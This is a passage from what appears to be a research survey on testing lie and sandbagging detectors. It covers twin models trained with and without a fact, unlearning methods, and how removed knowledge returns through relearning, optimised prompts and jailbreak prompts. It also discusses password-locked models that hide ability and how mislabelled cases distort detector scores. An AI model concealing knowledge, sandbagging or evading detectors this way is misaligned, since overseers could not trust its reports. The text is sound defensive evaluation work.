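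If no training document contained a fact and the model cannot infer it, the model does not know it. But a model can fail to learn a fact that was in its training data, so a tester still has to check that the twin trained on documents containing the fact knows it.

### Filtering out one topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a family of 6.9-billion-parameter models this way. The topic was the biology covered by WMDP's questions, which is harmless itself but stands in for knowledge of biological weapons. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens (word pieces) of web text, drawn from a pool of about 410 million documents, and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer text.

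The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 papers in WMDP's forget set, and the list was then pruned to 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of these terms passes without going to the second stage, and more than 90% of documents did. The second stage is a small classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It selects which of the remaining documents to remove.

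The "strong" and "weak" filters use the two filtering stages differently. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, which took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter is identical in the main stage of training but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models repeated some of the remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

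O'Brien and colleagues also scored a fill-in version of the multiple-choice questions, because a model can often guess the right option. In the fill-in version, the model never sees the four answers together. They computed the probability it gave to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its reply. For the multiple-choice version, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

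| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, fill-in (chance 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Biology, multiple choice (chance 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score at or near chance on the fill-in questions, with little or no loss of general knowledge. To rule out the possibility that the filtered models scored low only because they were unused to exam questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one about 99,000 practice questions on other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them remained.

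The intact twin is the weaker half of this pair. If it either knows an answer or guesses blindly, its score of 36.3% means that it knows the answers to only about 15% of the fill-in questions, or roughly 160 of the 1,076. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, so a tester who treated every correct answer as knowledge would mislabel many of its replies. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full multiple-choice set and used their remaining compute for filtering experiments. Longer training would probably have produced a more knowledgeable twin.

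### What further training brings back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

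This result measures how quickly the models learn. A model with no prior knowledge of the subject would also learn from 24,453 papers on it, so a rising score would not prove that the knowledge had been there before. O'Brien and colleagues ran a second, more informative test, in which they trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles that have little to do with the topic. Models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles could hardly have taught the circuit-breaking models the answers, so most of the knowledge must have been in their weights all along.

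One attack did raise the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their fill-in scores. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to a model's internal activations that would make it answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied that change while the model answered other questions. They suspect that the change activated a general skill at answering multiple-choice questions and did not uncover any knowledge of biology.

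O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than keep the models ignorant, by mixing false biology into the final stage of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the forget-set papers with wrong facts, subtly in one version and almost to the point of nonsense in the other. Neither version clearly improved on filtering, and the false papers often raised scores on the biology questions. The researchers think the papers made the models more sensitive to biological vocabulary, which helps with guessing. The failure matters little for honesty tests, because a model that has learned a false fact is mistaken rather than simply lacking the knowledge.

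### Missing facts and missing skills

Models trained on filtered data could still use facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without its abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, but circuit-broken models often could not answer.

The deprived twin can still use facts it is given, which weakens this method as a safeguard against misuse, since anyone with a search engine can supply what is missing. The same ability helps in an honesty test, because the twin can follow a question on the topic and lacks only the answer. The tester must keep that answer out of the prompt, the earlier conversation and any search tool. A tester could also give the deprived twin the abstract, so that the same model knows the answer to the same question. But anyone who reads the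 prompt could then catch a false denial, as with other beliefs that come from the conversation.

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) created a much broader gap in a model's knowledge. They filtered an educational web corpus down to 88 billion tokens of material that American children meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age eleven, and trained a 5-billion-parameter model on it. They also trained a control of the same size, with the same recipe, on the unfiltered corpus. When asked what Schrödinger's cat is, the control describes the physics thought experiment, while LittleLearner replies, "Schrödinger's cat is a cat with two faces." This answer is confident and false, but a lie detector should not flag it, because the model had no means of knowing better.

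On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, LittleLearner does well within the elementary curriculum and much worse beyond it, while the control does about equally well on both. In mathematics, the decline is gradual. LittleLearner solves fewer than half as many eighth-grade problems as the control, even with 1,024 attempts at each. It still solves some, so its inability at that level is only partial.

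Li, Zeller and colleagues tried to restore the missing mathematics in three ways:

- **Scale.** They trained versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Larger models did better within the curriculum and somewhat better on sixth- and seventh-grade problems, which resemble earlier arithmetic. On eighth-grade problems size made essentially no difference.
- **Further training.** They fine-tuned LittleLearner on elementary material, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. Scores beyond fifth grade rose only modestly, and it made no difference whether the reinforcement-learning problems were elementary or from all grades. The control gained much more.
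- **Examples in the prompt.** Three worked solutions to similar problems helped a little within the curriculum and not at all beyond it. Written explanations had no effect.

The last result differs from that of *Deep Ignorance*, where information in the prompt was enough, because the tasks were different. O'Brien and colleagues' models only had to find an answer in a passage, whereas LittleLearner had to carry out a procedure it had never practised. A prompt can supply a missing fact more easily than a missing skill, at least for a model of this size. Missing skills are therefore better examples of real inability for a sandbagging test, because a hint in the prompt is less likely to make up for them. Missing facts are better for testing a lie detector, since a lie is a statement about a particular fact.

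LittleLearner and its control are less closely matched, however, because LittleLearner lacks far more than the topic of any one question. Its predictions get steadily worse as text gets harder, while the control's hardly change. A probe that responded differently to the two models might be reacting to unfamiliar vocabulary or long sentences. O'Brien and colleagues' models differ by a narrower range of training documents, so a detector has fewer other differences to pick up.

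### Boundaries set by date, name or invention

Training data can also be restricted by date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931. The corpus had 260 billion tokens, according to a blog note on the release, also titled *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026). The fine-tuning data for the chat version included question-and-answer pairs taken from reference works of the same period.

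A cutoff date is easy to state and gives clear labels, since no text from 1930 can contain the outcome of the Second World War. The texts must be dated correctly, though, because a reprint with a modern preface would let in newer knowledge. Chat training on replies from a modern model would do the same. Li, Zeller and colleagues point out that a date limits which events the training data can cover but not how advanced the material is. Any modern counterpart would also differ in vocabulary, style and opinions, so the twins would be at least as poorly matched as LittleLearner and its control.

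Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, keep all the documents but use a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and the like with labels such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same label within a document but not across documents, so the model can still learn what sort of thing happens to people without learning which person it happened to. They trained matched pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. On LAMA, a set of simple factual statements to complete, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the original text scored 40.3%, and the one trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%. When the relevant passage was in the prompt, the anonymised model did slightly better, scoring 49.8% against 46.8%.

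This method leaks in two ways. The program misses 10–13% of names, though Cohen and colleagues think most of these are obscure. Descriptions can also identify someone without naming them, as in their example of the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, who was born in an island state.

A further problem for honesty tests is that Cohen and colleagues anonymise the questions as well as the training text, so one twin is asked about Barack Obama and the other about PERSON184. Nobody could say where PERSON184 was born, so the drop from 40.3% to 3.8% partly reflects what is missing from the question and is weaker evidence of the model's ignorance than it seems. The different questions also prevent us from comparing the twins on identical inputs, which is the main reason to use twins.

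Another method adds knowledge to one model instead of withholding it from another. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact in each language, they generated 200 to 300 short texts that state or imply it, written like adverts, news items or forum replies, and scattered these through the training data. They split the facts into sixteen groups and varied by group how often the facts appeared in each of two languages, using about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances.

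Experimenters know how heavily each fact was taught, and they can test the same model on both taught and untaught facts. In models trained on a single language, accuracy on four-option questions rose from 34% for untaught facts to 96% for the most heavily taught ones. One could extend this by training two models, each on a different half of the facts. For every question, one model would have been taught the answer and the other would not. Each model would be taught the answers to half the questions, so a general difference between the models could not be mistaken for a difference in knowledge. None of the papers discussed here tries this.

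Gaber and colleagues tested whether a model that reads a fact in one language can recall it in another. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, reading a fact in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the question. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. A model could therefore read a thousand Arabic texts about Arqous and still recall almost nothing about it in English. Labels of what a model knows can be wrong if they assume that knowledge carries over between languages. If a developer filters only the English documents, the model trained on the filtered data may still be able to answer questions about the topic in another language. If a tester checks the model trained on the unfiltered data in one language and runs the detector in another, that model may be unable to answer.

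For real facts, the closest thing to a known number of exposures is a record of where each fact appears. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) annotates the English Wikipedia so that one can look up every passage that mentions a given person, place or thing. A plain text search for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, misses passages that call them "Buffalo" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. The annotations combine Wikipedia's own links with programs that identify what ambiguous names and indirect references refer to. Even in long result lists, more than 97% of the passages found through the annotations are correct, while the share for text search fell as low as 27%.

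Gottesman and colleagues trained twelve models on this corpus, with up to 1 billion parameters, and saved about 4,000 intermediate versions. Since the record shows which training step introduced each passage, a tester could use a version from before the first mention of an entity as the non-knower and a later version as the knower. The two versions should be close together in time, because the later one will also have had more training on everything else. Exposure to a fact in training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn or retain it. The models correctly answer only 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying fame, but 66% of those in which the two entities often appear together in the corpus. They also forget some facts they learned earlier in training.

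### Why not simply ask about things that do not exist?

A tester can also question a model about something it doesn't know without training a new one, by inventing a person and asking where she was born, or by asking about an event that took place after training ended. No model can know the answer. The method takes almost no work, and it can be used on the largest commercial models, which outside researchers can't retrain.

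The objection holds when the goal is to find a lie detector's false alarms. If a model says it has never heard of an invented person and the detector flags the reply, the detector is wrong, and the tester doesn't need a twin to know that. Passing such questions is much weaker evidence that the detector works. Al Zami and colleagues showed with a text classifier that unanswerable questions tend to look different from ordinary ones, so a detector might pass by reacting to strange names or odd premises.

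A model may be able to answer questions about an invented person it has never read about, at least when the person has an ordinary name and the questions are multiple-choice. Gaber and colleagues built a second set of facts about people with common first names and surnames, and models that had never read these facts answered 60% of the four-option questions correctly, where chance is 25%. They suspect that real people with the same names, or flaws in how they generated the questions, helped the models answer.

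Questions about events after a model's training data ends avoid strange names, but it is hard to find a suitable model that knows the answers for comparison. A newer model that knows them will usually differ from the old one in size, data and training method, and any of these could change a detector's score. The old model could instead be tested on questions it can answer, but then the two sets of questions would differ, which could also change the score.

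With twins, the tester can ask the same answerable question of a model that has the knowledge and one that lacks it. If their replies also match, any detector that separates the models must be using a difference inside them. That difference might be a side effect of their different training, but it can't be the wording of the question, which is the main suspected cause when a detector does well on questions about invented people. Injected facts partly address the wording problem, because a question about Arqous is unanswerable for every model except one trained on text about it.

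### Cost, size and leaks

Each twin requires its own complete training run. The table lists the reported computing times, which are only roughly comparable because the processors differ.

| Work | Parameters | Training text | Processor-hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues, small model | 360 million | 7.2 billion tokens | 24 |
| Li, Zeller and colleagues | 5 billion | 88 billion tokens | 800 |
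| Gaber and colleagues, large model | 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 12,000–15,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion tokens | about 15,600 |

O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation of a training run. Li, Zeller and colleagues kept their filter affordable by having a language model label only a sample of the documents, then training cheaper classifiers on those labels. They estimate that labelling the whole corpus with the language model would have cost about $46 million.

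A research group can afford these sums, but the resulting models are far weaker than the ones that most need testing. O'Brien and colleagues also left out instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both twins would need the same conversational training, with the topic filtered out of that data too, before anyone could pressure them to lie or expect them to admit ignorance in conversation. A laboratory that is already training a large model would have to pay for a second run. Starting both twins from one partly trained model would be cheaper, and would probably keep their activations similar enough for one probe to work on both. But this only works for facts that the shared part of the training did not contain, which in practice are mostly invented ones.

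Filters also miss some documents on the topic and flag some that are unrelated. On labelled test documents, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98% of those on the topic, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were on the topic. Even the full two-stage filter removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software. The twin trained on filtered data may therefore not know things nobody meant to remove, so a tester should check that both twins know the other facts a question depends on.

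Documents that the filter misses are worse for the label. Li, Zeller and colleagues ran their filter on 6,000 passages above fifth-grade level from an outside collection, and it let 2.48% through. They read these and found that only three contained advanced concepts, while the others were mostly debris from web pages. They also searched the finished corpus for 126 phrases typical of higher grades and found them in 0.09% of passages. If those passages are of average length, they hold about 80 million tokens. Some of the matches may be harmless, but the count misses advanced material that uses none of the phrases.

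Leaks matter more for facts that appeared often in the unfiltered data. If a filter removes 98% of the 1,000 documents that state a fact, 20 remain. In Gaber and colleagues' small models, accuracy climbs fastest over the first 300 or so exposures, so 20 may be enough for a model to learn something, though they would have less effect in a corpus as large as O'Brien and colleagues'. Leaks are less of a problem for rarer facts, but those are also the facts that Gottesman and colleagues' models most often failed to learn, in which case the intact twin has not learned them either. Invented facts avoid this problem because the tester decides how often they appear.

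Even a perfect filter removes only statements of a fact, and a model may work out the fact from the remaining text. LittleLearner solved some sixth- and seventh-grade problems, which is a mild example because those problems overlap with arithmetic it had learned. More capable models can probably infer more, so a much larger twin may work out facts that a 7-billion-parameter twin can't. Arbitrary facts carry the least risk. A model that knows enough chemistry might deduce how two substances react, but it couldn't deduce from general knowledge that Arqous comes from celery.

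## Whether removed knowledge is gone, and what leftovers do to the scores

A developer who filters training data can cite the excluded documents as evidence that the model is ignorant. A tester who edits a finished model has no such record and must look for *residual knowledge*, which is knowledge the model still stores after removal, whether or not ordinary questions reveal it. The tester can establish four grades of absence, each of which supports a different label.

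| What the tester has established | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| The model does not answer when asked | Did not answer |
| No prompt or trigger brings the answer back | Cannot answer in conversation |
| Training on other removed facts does not bring it back | Has no hidden knowledge that related training restores |
| Only teaching the fact itself brings it back | Does not know |

As with models whose access to a fact is blocked, whether a tester should label a model "does not know" depends on the detector. A missing answer doesn't justify that label for any detector, because refusal training and sandbagging both produce one. If no prompt brings the answer back, the tester can count "I don't know" as honest, but a probe may still detect the fact. If training on other removed facts doesn't bring the answer back either, the tester has more reason to count it as a false alarm when a sandbagging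 test reports hidden ability. The label is safe for every detector only when the model has to be taught the fact from scratch.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as fully removed when the weights after unlearning give no help in guessing it. Formally, the mutual information between the answer and those weights is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then removed the fact. If removal is complete, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those produced by the same process in our world.

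### Looking for a prompt that works

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examines a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The forgetting held up fairly well on the measure those researchers had used, but on trivia questions the gap between this model and the original shrank, and the model consistently revealed more than a baseline amount of knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists other ways researchers have drawn out removed facts, including rewording the question, translating it, and adding a jailbreak prompt (text designed to get around a model's safety training).

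A tester can show that a particular prompt recovers removed knowledge, but can never rule out that some untried prompt would. A password-locked model, for example, gives the answer only when the prompt contains a specific string, which the tester may never try.

Searching harder for leftover knowledge can also mislead, because the prompt may supply the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examine a method that searches by computer for a 100-token string to put in front of every question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits. The method appeared to recover the answers to 55% of WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions. Each question has four options, so specifying its answer takes two bits, and the string is long enough to contain all of those answers, which take about 1,430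 bits.

This shows only that the answers would fit in the string. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the other answers. Feng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the answers could leak. They overfitted a small model to the test questions, used that model to search for a string, and gave the string to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the gain may have come from better handling of multiple-choice questions, so we don't know how many answers the string conveyed. Even so, a higher score with an optimised prompt does not prove that the model already had the knowledge.

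### The relearning test

The relearning test that Xiao and colleagues used on their unlearned models comes from Deeb and Roger. It avoids the search for a prompt and has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that nobody could guess one from the others. One of their sets covers the dates of twentieth-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975 and the release of Pac-Man in 1980.
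2. Divide the facts at random into five parts of 157 questions each.
3. Apply the unlearning method to all five parts.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the parts.
5. Question it on the fifth.

Deeb and Roger retrained the model on four parts of the unlearned facts and tested it on the fifth. The facts were independent, in the sense that knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help date a king's accession. If the fifth part returns, the model probably still had those facts and had only lost access to them. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts from plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test, so that a method could not pass by suppressing one style of question. Independent facts are hard to collect. WMDP has 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, and their filter for overlap kept only 785, though they say most of the discarded questions did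 not really overlap.

They measure the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the fifth part. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and tuned each method to cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods.

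The ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because a model can get some questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the model has regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Two controls support the test. One checks whether retraining can teach the answers. Deeb and Roger invented names with random birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and retrained it on four of the five parts. Its accuracy on the fifth part was at most 31.2%, where chance is 25%. The other checks whether the test detects knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then unlearned some of them while keeping the first half fixed, so the facts had to remain in the first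 half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then tried to remove them by unlearning. The recovery rate stayed below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was high for RMU. The fine-tuned model knew nearly all the birthdays, so a 35% recovery rate means an accuracy of about 35%, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen them. Facts added by fine-tuning may be more superficial and easier to remove. They are therefore a poor guide to how well a method removes pretraining knowledge, but convenient for a tester who only needs a model that doesn't know something.

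A flaw in the data had earlier led to the opposite conclusion. The first version of the birthday set listed some names twice with different years, and retraining appeared to recover the facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

Passing the test does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, because a skill does not divide into independent parts. For a skill, a tester can compare how quickly a model that had it removed and a model that was never taught it learn it, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean and arithmetic.

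### What methods from 2025 and 2026 score

Newer methods do much better on this test. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which block the output but leave the knowledge in other layers untouched. Their method finds the blocks of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set and places them in a copy of the original model. It then applies unlearning to those blocks there, where no cover layer can mask what remains. The table compares this method, on Llama 3 8B, with the strongest combination that Xiao and colleagues tested, on Llama-3.1-8B. "Years" is the set of dated events.

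| Model and facts | Before unlearning | RMU, after retraining | Newer method, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, WMDP | 65.6% | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3, Years | 63.2% | 68.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3, invented birthdays | 99.3% | 88.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1, WMDP biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1, Years | 68.4% | 64.3% | 30.9% |

On the Years questions, Llama 3 scored higher after RMU and retraining than it had originally. The retraining probably also gave it practice with the question format, which is why Deeb and Roger also retrain the original model before comparing the two.

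Guo and colleagues report a score of 80.2% on the birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference and then retraining, which conflicts with Deeb and Roger's figures. The model still scored 64.9% before retraining, so the unlearning was limited, which may explain part of the gap. If Guo and colleagues used the earlier birthday set with repeated names, that would also raise the score.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports low accuracy after retraining for a method called JensUn. The researchers removed facts on five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Splitting by topic makes retraining less likely to teach the model the tested answers, but it may also weaken the test. If each topic was suppressed separately, the other three could stay suppressed even though the model still contains the facts.

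Some of these tests are small. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), which introduced the CIR technique that Xiao and colleagues build on, reports results on 112 biology questions. Sondej and Yang test on a fifth of these at a time, or about 22 questions, so a single question changes the score by more than four points unless they average over several splits.

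### Why knowledge comes back, and when the test supplies it

Sondej and Yang explain why training on other facts can bring back removed knowledge. They found that an update that makes a model forget that Paris is the capital of France disrupts its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain about 84% as strongly. Most of the activations involved are common to both facts, and the update damages this shared part. Training on other facts then repairs it, which makes the removed fact accessible again.

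The evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs. In each, the researchers recorded the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions when its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Later fine-tuning never raised accuracy above that recorded level. The unlearning done before the loss rose by 0.1% therefore lasted, but fine-tuning could usually reverse the rest. A tester can treat a rise in loss on retained text as a warning that the knowledge may still be there.

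If fine-tuning restores access to knowledge the model still has, the training text doesn't need to be about the removed facts. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) studies *benign relearning*, in which the new data gives no direct information about the test questions. Feng and colleagues cite a result from Łucki and colleagues, in which an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on only five examples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%.

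Compression may also bring knowledge back. Xiao and colleagues mention quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, as a possible way this could happen, but they did not test it. Rounding can cancel a small change to a weight, so the tester should check for residual knowledge in the same version of the model that the detector will be tested on.

Retraining can also teach a model to guess. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though it had never seen those facts. The invented authors are evidently similar enough that learning about some helps a model guess about others. A score after retraining therefore needs a baseline from a model that was never taught the facts but received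 the same retraining. Deeb and Roger have this baseline only for the birthdays.

Whether removed knowledge seems to return also depends on how the answers are scored. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned biology. Accuracy returned to about the original level when they scored the letter the model chose, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. A tester should check for residual knowledge in the format that the detector's test will use, and preferably in others.

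Even a successful relearning test does not rule out inference. Wang and colleagues showed that a model may work out a removed fact from related ones, and that this gets harder to prevent as more facts are removed. On Qwen3.5-27B, their score for weakening the chains of related facts that support each target averaged 0.99 with 50 target facts, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. They had chosen the best-supported facts first, and their search may have found fewer of the chains behind the later ones. An honesty test would probably need hundreds of removed facts, so the same problem would arise.

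### When an ignorant model looks knowledgeable

The opposite error is to conclude that a model has kept its knowledge because it does well on questions whose answers can be guessed. The *no-knowledge baseline*, the score a model can reach without knowing the answers, can be far above random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

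They built two subsets to reduce this problem. The three models that saw only the answer options chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Removing those 405 left 868 questions for the "robust" multiple-choice subset. For the fill-in subset, they used OpenAI's o3 model to find questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as one with the option "Both A and C". They removed 197 such questions, which left 1,076.

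The next table shows accuracy on the full multiple-choice set and its two parts. These figures come from a separate breakdown and differ slightly from those given earlier for the robust subset.

| | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

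As expected, the filtered models do much better on the guessable questions than on the robust ones. But the strong filter also lowered accuracy by 24 points on the guessable questions, compared with less than 9 on the robust ones. Knowledge of biology evidently helps with the guessable questions too, perhaps because a model can rule out options it knows to be false. Dropping those questions to reduce guessing therefore also stops the test from measuring some real knowledge.

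A simple correction turns accuracy into an estimate of how much a model knows. Suppose it knows a share *k* of the answers and gets the rest right at the baseline rate *b*. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and solving for *k* gives

share known = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With four equally likely options, an accuracy of 34% implies that the model knows about 12% of the answers. With 157 questions, the margin of error is about seven points of accuracy either way, so the share known could be anywhere from 2% to 22%. The estimate also assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that eliminated one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three would score about 33% without knowing any of the answers.

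The choice of baseline can affect the estimate of a model's knowledge more than sampling error does. The unfiltered model scores 52.8% on the full set, which implies that it answers 37% of the questions from knowledge if the baseline is 25%. The estimate is only 13% if the baseline is 46%, the score from choosing the longest option, and 21% if it is 39.9%, the strongly filtered model's score. This last baseline is the most realistic if the filtered model really lacks the knowledge, because it then shows how well a similar model scores by guessing. The filtered model's near-chance score on the fill-in questions supports that assumption.

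A model that scores below the baseline may have learned to avoid the right answers, which requires some ability to recognise them, so its low score does not show deeper ignorance. Guo and colleagues' model scored 28.0% after retraining, but only 16.5% just after unlearning a set of general-knowledge questions. Random guessing on 157 questions would rarely score that low. But they tested many combinations of method and dataset, so one unusually low score could also be chance.

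### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Suppose a tester compares cases in which a model conceals knowledge (the positives) with cases labelled ignorant. Let *A* be the detector's true AUROC, and let *e* be the fraction of "ignorant" cases in which the model is really concealing knowledge. Assume the detector gives these mislabelled cases the same range of scores as the positives.

In each pair of cases that AUROC compares, the one labelled ignorant really is ignorant with probability 1 − *e*, and the positive then scores higher with probability *A*. With probability *e*, both cases are concealed knowledge, and which one scores higher is a coin toss. Therefore

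measured AUROC = (1 − *e*)*A* + *e*/2

If *e* is 0.2, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to have 0.86, and even a perfect detector appears to have only 0.90. If the tester knows only that *e* is between 0 and 0.2, a detector measured at 0.86 could have a true AUROC anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95.

False alarms suffer more. If the detector flags a share *t* of real positives and a share *f* of truly ignorant cases, then

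measured false-positive rate = (1 − *e*)*f* + *et*

If 5% of the cases labeled ignorant are mislabeled (*e* = 0.05), a detector that catches 90% of concealment and wrongly flags 1% of truly ignorant cases will have a measured false-positive rate of 5.45%. More than four-fifths of those apparent false alarms are correct detections. A weaker detector that catches only 50% of concealment, with the same true false-positive rate, would have a measured rate of 3.45% and look more reliable. The better detector's measured rate would stay below 1.1% only if no more than about one label in 900 were wrong.

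Relearning tests give a rough idea of how large *e* might be. In Xiao and colleagues' best result on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, accuracy was 57.6% before unlearning and 31.6% after unlearning and retraining. With a baseline of 25%, the retrained model has about a fifth of the original's knowledge, so *e* could be about 0.2 if a tester used only questions that the original could answer. For plain RMU, which returned to 54.6%, it could be about 0.9. But without a control, we can't tell whether a never-taught Llama would also reach 31% after the same retraining, as the model in the birthday control did. If it would, *e* for Xiao and colleagues' method is close to zero.

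Mistakes about the intact model also lower the score. If a fraction *g* of the supposed positives are really ignorance, and the detector scores them like other ignorant cases, the same reasoning gives

measured AUROC = (1 − *e* − *g*)*A* + (*e* + *g*)/2

O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model probably got about 58% of its correct fill-in answers by guessing. If a tester had the model deny knowing all of its correct answers and labelled every denial as concealment, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score about 0.69, even if every label on the deprived twin were right.

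These formulas fail when the mislabelled cases do not resemble the group they really belong to. An RMU model may still store a fact, but because its activations are scrambled, a probe may give it the same score as a model that never learned the fact. The measured AUROC then stays at *A*, and the test does not show that the detector misses this kind of stored knowledge. Leftovers can also score higher than ordinary positives, for instance if training the model to refuse left a strong signal, and the measured AUROC then falls further than the formula predicts. In general, the *e*/2 in the first formula becomes *eB*, where *B* is the probability that a positive scores above a mislabelled case.

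If a tester cleans up the labels by using the detector to find leftovers, and removes every "ignorant" case it flags, the measured false-positive rate will be zero, whether the detector is excellent or flags 30% of cases at random. Using a similar probe trained on the same data is only slightly better, because it and the detector are likely to make the same mistakes.

The tester should instead base the labels on the training record, or on a relearning test run on a copy of the model, and fix them before running the detector. A relearning test mostly measures how much knowledge remains across the whole set. On multiple-choice questions, it cannot reliably identify which facts remain, because any single correct answer may be a guess. It is therefore better to use the result to estimate *e* and report the detector's score as a range than to use it to remove individual cases.

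## Traces that removal leaves in a model, and the controls for them

A test can mislead even when every label is correct. Suppose every case of concealment comes from an intact model and every case of ignorance comes from an unlearned copy. A detector can then separate the two groups perfectly by identifying the edited model, even if it cannot tell whether a model has the knowledge. It would be relying on a *removal artifact*, a change in outputs or activations caused by the removal procedure rather than by the missing knowledge.

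### What each method leaves behind

*Unlearners Can Lie* gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of its cardiovascular risks. When asked about Vioxx, a model unlearned with NPO repeats abnormal tokens, while one unlearned with RMU invents a description. A model that had never read about Vioxx might also invent one, but we would have no reason to expect it to repeat abnormal tokens.

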